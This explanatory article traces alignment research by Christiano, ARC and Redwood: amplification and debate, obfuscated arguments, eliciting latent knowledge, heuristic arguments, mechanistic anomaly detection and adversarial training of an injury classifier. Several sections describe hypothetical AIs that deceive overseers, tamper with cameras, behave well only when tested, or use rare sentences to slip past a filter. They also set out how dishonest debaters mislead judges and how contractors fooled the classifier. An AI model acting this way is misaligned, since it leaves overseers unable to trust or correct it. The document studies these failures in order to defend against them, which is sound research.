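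Alex Flint illustrates the idea in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* with a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets accurately many days ahead. They can check its predictions against the sky, but if the network has in some sense learned why the planets move as they do, it hasn't been trained to report that explanation.

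Asking smaller questions does not help, because the network did not acquire its knowledge by reasoning in small steps. Training compared a vast number of possible models with the data and kept one that fitted. The finished network has no full record of those comparisons, and repeating them for each question would take too much computation, so the work can't be divided among copies of the network. For example, a network trained on enough Finnish and English can translate a Finnish sentence, but people who know only English cannot do so by dividing the sentence into parts, however many people take part.

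Developers could decline to use knowledge of this kind, but Christiano thought they would lose to competitors who used it. He compared developers who declined to a company that bases every decision on quick tests of things it can easily measure. The company would erode what it could not measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality.

For this reason, Christiano doubted in 2020 that amplification could be a complete solution by itself, but in the same essay he called it "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said no. A month later he published a different algorithm designed for inaccessible knowledge. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the plan, later asked him how the two fitted together. Christiano answered that the 2020 essay had mostly restated hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier.

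### The debate experiments

Work on debate, a method closely related to amplification, revealed the other limit. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for and against an answer, and that a human judge then decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. The complete argument is a tree that may have far more steps than the judge could read. But if a false argument always contains a false step, the honest debater can steer the debate to that step, and the judge has to settle only that one. Amplification depends on the same sort of tree. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described debate as "pretty closely related" to amplification.

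Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge with little time could in principle supervise answers to problems that would take far longer to solve directly. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Nobody expected this of real debaters, but researchers hoped that clever ones could still find their way through a huge argument.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which human debaters argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems about icebergs, trains on circular tracks and balls on strings. Online workers judged poorly at first, partly because many were not paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but could not work out the answers alone.

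Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later. Cross-examination deals with this by letting an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

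No change of rules stopped what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. He picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, and asserts

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

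Exactly one of these is false, since if $A$ is true, it does not imply $F$. Nobody knows which one. He then defends $A$ with another even-chance statement $B$, by asserting $B\Rightarrow A$ and $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$, and defends $A\Rightarrow F$ the same way. If the claim he is defending is true, both new assertions are true, and if it is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

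The judge cannot just distrust long arguments in which one mistake is fatal, because honest debaters sometimes need them. Honest arguments about the physics problems had about 30 steps with less than half the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step for the honest side to win. A liar can object that such an argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, which is the same objection an honest debater makes to an obfuscated argument. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense which argument is suspicious, but because she learned to do this from examples, she may be unable to break her judgment into steps that a layperson can check.

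Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. Such arguments may still be much longer than an unaided human could follow, but the two no longer hoped to verify arguments vastly longer than anything the debaters could write out. According to a reply in the comments on the write-up, amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the current model cannot answer, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of questions from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

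The experiment was modest. They published no figures for how often judges chose the wrong side. They claimed that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes, the answer was "not systematically". They acknowledged that Geoffrey Irving (the first author of the debate paper) and others had raised the general problem years before. They newly observed that people arguing in ordinary language can often produce such arguments, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a few special cases such as codebreaking.

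### Imitative generalization and the search for failure stories

Christiano's algorithm for knowledge that comes from patterns in data is called imitative generalization. Developers normally let training find any network that predicts the data. Here they would search instead for a set of notes that a person can understand and use to predict the data. Roughly, they choose the notes $z$ that maximise

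$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z),$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the notes, and each further term measures how well a person who believes them predicts an outcome $y_i$ from the circumstances $x_i$. In Flint's world the search might turn up Newton's law of gravitation, which is short and predicts the planets well. Someone who has the law can also work out things that nobody can look up in the sky, such as how heavy a planet is. People would need help to use long or difficult notes, and amplification could supply it.

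In *My research methodology* (March 2021), Christiano explained how he tested such ideas. He calls a system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a way of training AI, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces such a system or is too inefficient to compete with less careful methods. The story can be far-fetched as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm or looks for a new algorithm. If he doesn't, he makes the algorithm more precise until he finds such a story or the algorithm is ready to try on real models.

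He used amplification as one of his examples. An AI learns a model of the physical world from video, including things off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The AI finds a plan in which that code takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction. Amplification gives the people no access to what the AI has learned about the code, so they approve the plan.

Imitative generalization is supposed to prevent this, but Christiano found a story in which it fails too. Suppose the best notes describe the world atom by atom. An explanation of which atoms make up a person would make the notes longer and so less plausible, say by a factor of a million, which would lower the first term of the formula by about 14. The explanation would not improve the predictions, because the atoms already determine every pixel of the video. The search therefore leaves it out, and the notes predict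 the video without mentioning people.

His first version of this story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains that computer. He decided that the problem would recur with any model whose concepts were simple but alien to humans, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

Christiano had originally written that egregious misalignment felt like an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", which people should be able to avoid whatever neural networks turn out to be like. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that "strange" was a bizarre word for something they both considered the default result of optimising for almost anything. He argued that the word would lead a newcomer to assume that an AI goes wrong only if somebody adds unusual code to it, when nobody could yet sketch a program that reliably avoids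 going wrong. He thought Christiano was taking for granted safety technology that did not exist.

Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He compared the failure to a malicious file that starts recording your keystrokes when you unzip it. Carelessly written software allows this by default, he argued, but good programming should be able to prevent it. He also denied that people trying to build useful AI would by default get the same result as optimising for almost anything. Another commenter remarked that most possible bridges would fall down, yet most bridges people build stay up. The reply was that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall.

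That reply is a good argument against confidence, but Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and said that his hope came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Most of his optimism about AI in general came instead from thinking it fairly likely that improvised methods would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

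### The diamond in the vault

ARC's first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), addressed the problem that imitative generalization had left unsolved. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the AI, called the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe. Some sequences are far too complicated for them to follow, so they might approve one that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with the camera.

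The predictor must in some sense have accounted for the tampering to predict the picture. Developers therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy scenes in which people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be truthful about hard ones.

But two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy scenes. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would convert that into terms like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator looks at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. If the robber has taken the diamond but the video still shows it in the vault,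 the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training data favor the simulator. If people mislabel 20 scenes out of 10,000, the translator scores 9,980 and the simulator, which makes the same mistakes, scores 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. One builder proposal uses amplification, debate or something similar to help the people who label the scenes understand the world much better. They could then correctly label attacks that would fool an ordinary person, and a reporter that imitated an ordinary person would get those scenes wrong. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI assistants are honest and work as intended.

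The breaker answers that a model may learn something in training with fewer resources than any method would need to explain it to people. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With realistic resources, even well-assisted people will then have learned less than the predictor. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people does perfectly in training, but it will not report tampering if the AI running the vault fools the camera by exploiting something they never learned.

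Another of the builder's ideas relies on the predictor computing the theft before it computes the video. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the theft has been computed, while the human simulator has to wait for the video, so a penalty for relying on late stages of the computation should favour honesty. The breaker describes a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. At the moment of tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether he will steal it, but what people will believe is already settled. A reporter that answers as soon as either the truth or the human's belief can be determined will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

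They also tried penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, and found cases in which honest translation is the more complicated or slower option. They thought the case against the speed penalty was weaker and left that idea open. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

In early 2022, ARC offered the public cash prizes for good proposals on how to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for promising ideas, but none solved the problem in the worst case. ARC later turned its own research to heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof.

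### How far Christiano abandoned amplification

In his November 2021 comment, Christiano called imitative generalization "pretty contiguous" with amplification and said it rested on very similar assumptions. He considered both to be training strategies rather than paradigms. His method of proposing such strategies and then trying to break them stayed the same.

The record mostly supports Christiano. In 2018 he was already trying to get models to explain their reasoning, and ELK is a more precise version of that problem. The ELK report also includes amplification as a possible way to give the human labellers assistants, but it was no longer central to the plan. Christiano and colleagues write that he had explored the obstacles to amplification and debate, and thought the worst difficulties would remain even if those methods succeeded.

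He explained why most fully in the comments on *My research methodology*, when Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked what had made old objections persuasive. Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he thought that something like amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. He said the problem with very large trees, which the debate experiments had exposed, "should have been obvious in advance", but too many parts of the plan might have been broken for him to examine each one properly. He was recalling these events in 2021, so his account may be neater than what happened, though the FAQ confirms what he was working on in 2018.

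If the dates are right, Christiano had concluded from argument that amplification was incomplete more than two years before the debate write-up. He also published imitative generalization some months before it, though the experiments may already have been influencing him by then. The experiments still provided evidence that is hard to get from argument alone. Christiano said he had discussed some of these issues before 2018 without knowing whether they would require a fundamental change or only small adjustments. In the experiments, he and Barnes repeatedly adjusted the rules, but obfuscated arguments remained a problem, which suggests that small adjustments were not enough.

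Christiano's research method also meant that good experimental results could do little to save amplification. He would consider a technique inadequate, even if it worked on every existing model, if somebody could describe a plausible future case in which it failed. He called this a personal choice and acknowledged that most researchers care more about whether an algorithm works in the real world. Irving, for example, worried less about the same problems, according to Christiano, partly because he wanted something good enough for practice. Christiano therefore demoted amplification without predicting that it would fail.

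Christiano's years in applied work may explain the timing of the ELK report. He turned to applied work in 2016, which he said was a large part of why his views then stopped changing so quickly. He already had these doubts in 2018 and could have written the report sooner if he had been working on theory full-time. He returned to theory in 2021 "for a variety of reasons" that he did not list, but he denied that he had gone back because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready.

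### Later answers to obfuscated arguments

Irving and others kept working on debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why debaters can't write out the whole argument for someone to check. An argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be impossibly long in a form a human can judge, so debaters still have to choose which parts of it to examine.

In June 2025 Irving, by then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and two co-authors proposed prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example with 1,024 steps, an honest estimator no longer has to find the false step. It can give every step a probability slightly below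 1, and the dishonest prover, which can't find the mistake either, cannot identify which estimate is wrong.

Because of this protection, honest provers are guaranteed to be able to win only with arguments whose conclusions do not change much when the estimates are slightly off. A correct proof with a thousand essential steps does not meet this condition. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats the steps as independent, the whole proof has a probability of only 37%.

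Barnes wrote that the result should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. A defender replied that false answers should no longer win under the new rules, and that the only remaining problem is completeness, meaning that some true answers may lose. That is progress on safety, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano had been just as concerned about true answers losing, because they believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to check.

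By 2026 researchers were training models on debates. A research update that July reported that reinforcement learning on debate games had made the models' proposals more accurate, and that "judge hacking" had appeared. No leading developer seems to train its models by iterated amplification as Christiano first described it, but parts of the method are common. Developers let a model reason at length or hand work to copies of itself, then train the next model on the best results. Usually an automatic test or another model's score determines which results are best, and no person has to understand the steps.

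## The Alignment Research Center: from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

Only a few ideas for training an honest reporter survived the ELK report. The one Christiano and his co-authors liked best was to examine why a model's predictions fit together. During 2022 ARC moved almost entirely to working on this idea. It required a precise account of what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, which nobody had. ARC has been working on one ever since, although it now wants the explanations for a different purpose.

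### Explaining normal behaviour

Christiano described the new approach in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of the AI that guards a diamond. When the diamond is safe, the AI predicts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree about its position, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Suppose researchers can explain how the AI's internal computations produce this pattern. The explanation is roughly that the AI represents light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that does not change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the AI still predicts an unchanged picture, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms changed. A detector could flag this prediction even if nobody had thought of the robber's trick.

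Christiano called this mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but a model may process a strange input normally, or an ordinary input in a new way. He hoped the mechanistic method would also catch an AI that gives honest answers during training only to survive, because its answers would later depend on its strategy instead of its beliefs.

His proposed test assumes that the explanation consists of many mechanisms and that nobody knows which are bad. Researchers know only that tampering is rare in the training data, say under 1% of the cases where the diamond looks safe. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of those cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones. A new prediction passes only if every such set can account for it.

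Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three mechanisms cover 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of cases. The first two together cover 99.5%, so the test flags any prediction that depends on the third. Without the second, the others cover only 70.5%, which is below the required 99%, so predictions that depend on the second pass. But if normal behaviour came from 200 mechanisms covering 0.5% each, researchers could leave out any one of them and still cover 99.5%, so the test would flag everything.

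Christiano considered such false alarms manageable. He worried more about new kinds of good behaviour. An AI trained only on nights without robbers might know a clever way to stop one, and the detector could treat that defence like a hacked camera. Vaniver, a reader commenting on Christiano's post, argued that in the typical important case, people want things done for unusual reasons. Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors look right for the same reason, that the diamond is still there, whereas a robber has to tamper with each of them. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

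Christiano based the move to heuristic arguments on theoretical reasoning and cited no experiment. He remarked that existing models do not pose hard instances of ELK, so there was little to experiment on. The idea had been in the ELK report since 2021, so its appeal alone can't explain why ARC changed agendas when it did. The most likely explanation is that ARC still couldn't get the alternatives to work. ARC's public contest in early 2022 had produced no solution either, though Christiano didn't mention it as a reason.

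The weakest part of the plan was finding explanations for real models. Even with a good definition of an explanation, he saw "a good chance" that this would prove impossible. He continued partly because the cases where his search methods failed looked like cases where any approach to ELK would fail.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, therefore turned to the looser reasoning that mathematicians use about statements they can't prove. Its main ingredient is a default guess. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, estimate the average of their product as

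$$\mathbb E[XY]\approx\mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y],$$

and revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

The main example in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. For $N$ equal to a million, this estimate is 5,239, but the true count is 8,169.

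The estimate doesn't account for the obvious fact that if $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$. Under independence, both would be odd a quarter of the time, but they are both odd half the time, so the estimate has to double. Independence also implies that both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. The correct probability is 1/3, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Each larger prime lowers it a little more. Together these corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32.

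The estimate still has an error, because the density $1/\ln N$ is right for numbers near a million but smaller numbers are more often prime. *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, from the American Mathematical Society, explains that the usual remedy when counting single primes is to add up the changing density across the whole range. Doing the same for pairs replaces $N/(\ln N)^2$ with $\int_2^N dx/(\ln x)^2$.

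| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 5,239 |
| Both numbers are odd or both even | 10,478 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 6,917 |
| Primes are more common among small numbers | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1%, but one of the corrections made it worse. After the correction for 3, the estimate was only 310 too low. The correction for 5 is valid, but it left the estimate 801 too low because the earlier error had been offsetting another. Christiano and colleagues say that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. They also say that someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually succeed, which is a drawback in a tool meant to catch deceptive AI.

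Such an estimate can also be badly wrong. The same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ again predicts 5,239 pairs of primes below a million. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Until somebody notices this, the presumption of independence supports both predictions equally well.

### What a heuristic estimator must satisfy

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that does this kind of reasoning automatically, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, it returns an estimate even when given no arguments.

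They listed six requirements. The estimate of a known constant must equal that constant, and the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, its estimate must not be negative. Irrelevant arguments must not change an estimate, and neither must repeating or reordering the relevant ones. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product must equal the product of their estimates.

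An estimator can easily satisfy some of these and break others. A simple example is one that takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2.

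Estimating how often a logic circuit outputs 1 by treating every gate as independent can fail even for a tiny circuit. In one circuit with three inputs, this method gives 47% when the correct answer is 25%, because two of the gates share an input, and in a neural network nearly everything shares inputs. ARC's best attempt was a much more sophisticated method that tracked a specified set of correlations, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

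Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements, but did not prove that none exists. Eric Neyman continued the work in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which examines how the requirements about sums and proofs apply to logic circuits.

A deeper assumption is that explanations exist. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), another ARC paper, states this as the no-coincidence principle, that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had asked why his colleagues sometimes believe statements they cannot prove, and ARC took up the question. For example, a circuit built from randomly chosen reversible gates that scrambles strings of $N$ bits should behave like a random shuffle of all $2^N$ strings, so the chance that it leaves every string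 unchanged is 1 in $(2^N)!$. For three bits that is already 1 in 40,320. If a large circuit did leave every string unchanged, ARC would expect a reason, for instance that its second half undoes its first.

In 2025 ARC turned the informal principle into a precise conjecture about circuits with a similarly improbable property. Roughly, the conjecture is that each such circuit has a short explanation that a fast program could check, while almost no random circuit has an explanation the program would accept. The informal principle is very hard to refute, because someone who fails to find an explanation may not have looked hard enough.

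### Tests on language models

Other researchers tried anomaly detection on real models before ARC had defined what it meant by an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, tested detectors on models deliberately trained on altered data to behave oddly. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. An earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods it covers consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. These results are evidence against the detectors people can build now, but they are little evidence against ARC's proposal, because none of these detectors used an explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

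Developers want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic, but if it does so once in a hundred million uses, a million test runs will probably show nothing. In ARC's own experiment in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a harmless version of this problem. They estimated how often small language models would each choose a particular unlikely word on randomly generated text. The true rates lay between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand.

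They compared two kinds of method with counting how often the rare word appeared. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare word, tests many of them, and corrects for having favored those inputs. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores it gives possible words, and uses that distribution to calculate the probability that the rare word would score highest. Both methods did better than counting, and importance sampling did best.

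This was the less welcome result for ARC, because extrapolation is closer to what it wants. Extrapolation can estimate the rate of a behaviour without an example of it. Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, and a model that recognises tests might not show the behaviour on any input the testers can produce. Wu and Hilton concluded that the problem needed new methods. ARC carried on, and nothing in its later accounts suggests that this experiment changed its direction.

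### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the single goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it did so because it had been producing estimates with "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether they were good enough.

The goal rests on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an estimate of its mean with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the output's variance. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. According to the principle, there is always an estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be as large as the network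 and just as unreadable to people, since only the estimator has to use it.

The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not managed to define. The working idea is that it must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's outputs average 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs but continue to assume an average of 0 for the rest until it had an explanation of why the network keeps producing 1. This caution is reasonable for a program that might behave well only when tested, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

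ARC hopes that an estimator that only matches sampling in the worst case will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. For example, suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Measuring the disaster's probability directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs.

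The first statement of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC now requires a single explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

Nearly all the successes of ARC's work on heuristic arguments have been on untrained networks. ARC found a method that competes with sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method carries summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, from one layer to the next. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

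In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, beginning with networks 256 units wide and eight hidden layers deep. ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any technique, but ARC strongly expected the best to avoid sampling. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, a contestant's write-up from August 2026 under the name "skibidi toilet", deals with networks 32 layers deep. Cubature estimates an average by evaluating a function at carefully chosen points, which is much closer to sampling than to the methods ARC has in mind. If such methods keep winning on deep networks, ARC's expectation will look doubtful, although it could still hold for trained networks.

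By then mechanistic anomaly detection was no longer central to ARC's agenda. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the most recent account of the agenda on ARC's blog, an ARC researcher lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture. ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

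ARC gave lower priority to its 2022 question of whether an explanation still applies to a given input, and again no experiment caused the change. After four years, ARC still could not state that question mathematically, but it could state the question about sampling and check its answers.

### Objections from inside and outside

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. ARC drew attention to his critique on its blog. Matolcsi wrote that he had never fully understood what Christiano and Mark Xu had in mind, so they might have answers he had missed.

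His most serious objection concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and an explanation of its behaviour has to accept this as a brute fact about its training text. But if explanations can include brute facts, one might be that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to. A deceptive model would also fit that description until it stopped behaving nicely. A researcher at ARC at first replied that the problem could wait, but after further thought agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

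By 2026, ARC had a bolder answer: it aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and it accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside. In chess, the explanation would have to derive even the value of a queen, by predicting how much less often the model wins without one. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not adopt it. This answer is clearer than the one Matolcsi had to work with, but ARC admits that it makes the first step of the plan harder. ARC has yet to complete that step for any interesting trained network.

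Another sceptic looked for the central idea and came to think there wasn't one. In this sceptic's view, statistical estimates and chains of logic are separate kinds of reasoning, and examples such as twin primes happen to involve both but do not show that a single formal system could unite them. ARC's best answer would be an estimator that meets the 2022 requirements, but it has not produced one.

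Cryptography raises a further difficulty. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. It hopes this will take no more compute than the training itself, which would at most double the total.

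### Christiano's return

Christiano left ARC for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jacob Hilton led ARC's research in his absence. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still advises the Center one day a week. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and its safety committee. In his government role, he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

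When he returned, Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC is meant as a backup for that case. He gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thought its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

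He divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he considers less than 50% likely. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered by hand, which gives him some hope that an automatic search could explain the patterns that training finds automatically. But nobody selected the patterns inside a language model for being easy to explain, whereas mathematicians can choose which patterns to pursue.

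Christiano also accepts the main argument against working at ARC. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work, but AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. Someone who considers this the larger danger has good reason to work on applying those methods well.

Since 2016, he has come to think that he underrated the scientific study of how AI systems behave. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

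ARC's current plans are easier to prove wrong than its earlier ones. An older statement said that ARC would keep to similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to branch out. Those conditions could have justified stopping at almost any time or never. On his return, Christiano wrote that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure inside a network into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

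## Redwood Research and the adversarial-training project

Christiano also proposed the first large project of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley, California, founded to test alignment methods on real language models. In October 2021, it had ten staff, and its board consisted of its chief executive Nate Thomas, Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its researchers were training a filter to stop a story-writing AI from ever describing a character being injured, as practice for preventing rare but catastrophic mistakes by much more powerful systems.

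The filter fell well short of that goal. Redwood first presented the results too favourably, then publicly corrected itself. It later dropped a second agenda, the study of models' internal computations.

### Why Redwood practised on stories

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained its purpose to Daniel Filan (2022) in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP. Following Christiano, he divided alignment into two problems. The first is judging whether an AI's output is good, which amplification addresses. The second is training a system to behave well even when nobody is checking. This problem would remain even if people could judge every output perfectly, because careful judgement takes too much work to apply to everything a system does in use, and a powerful system might need only a few bad actions to cause a disaster.

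Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Most earlier work had been on image recognition, where the attacker could change a picture only slightly. Redwood let the attacker use any input, and aimed to train a model that never failed in one particular way.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in stories to represent catastrophes. Their system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that did not introduce an injury or reveal that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. The researchers chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them but nobody can write a program that does so reliably. Researchers could run an automatic test millions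 of times, but Ziegler thought people supervising a future AI would probably not have one.

Redwood fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on fan fiction. Because of an early mistake in sorting the files, a great many of the stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. This model proposed sentences, and a smaller classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that each one contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and drew another, up to 100 times.

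### Attacking the classifier

Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples labelled by contractors. It then collected three more sets of examples designed to fool the classifier.

Contractors first wrote passages themselves. A web page showed them the classifier's score as they typed, and they could submit a passage if it clearly contained an injury but scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples. Next, Redwood had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase passages like these, kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and paid people to check which ones still contained an injury. Checking is much quicker than writing, so this added 12,514 examples.

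For the last set, contractors rewrote existing violent passages using a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the classifier's score. The tool found these words from the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word's internal representation. When a contractor clicked on a word, another language model suggested plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one passage, a man tries to slash a boy after losing his sword, and the tool offered "katana", "scythe" and "machete" in place of "sword". Contractors had to fool the classifier without removing the injury. They produced another 4,904 examples this way.

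Contractors were free to write sentences that the story generator would almost never produce. Ziegler's reason was that a deceptive generator could choose an unusual sentence to get past the filter. How often a well-behaved generator writes such a sentence would then not predict how often a deceptive one would.

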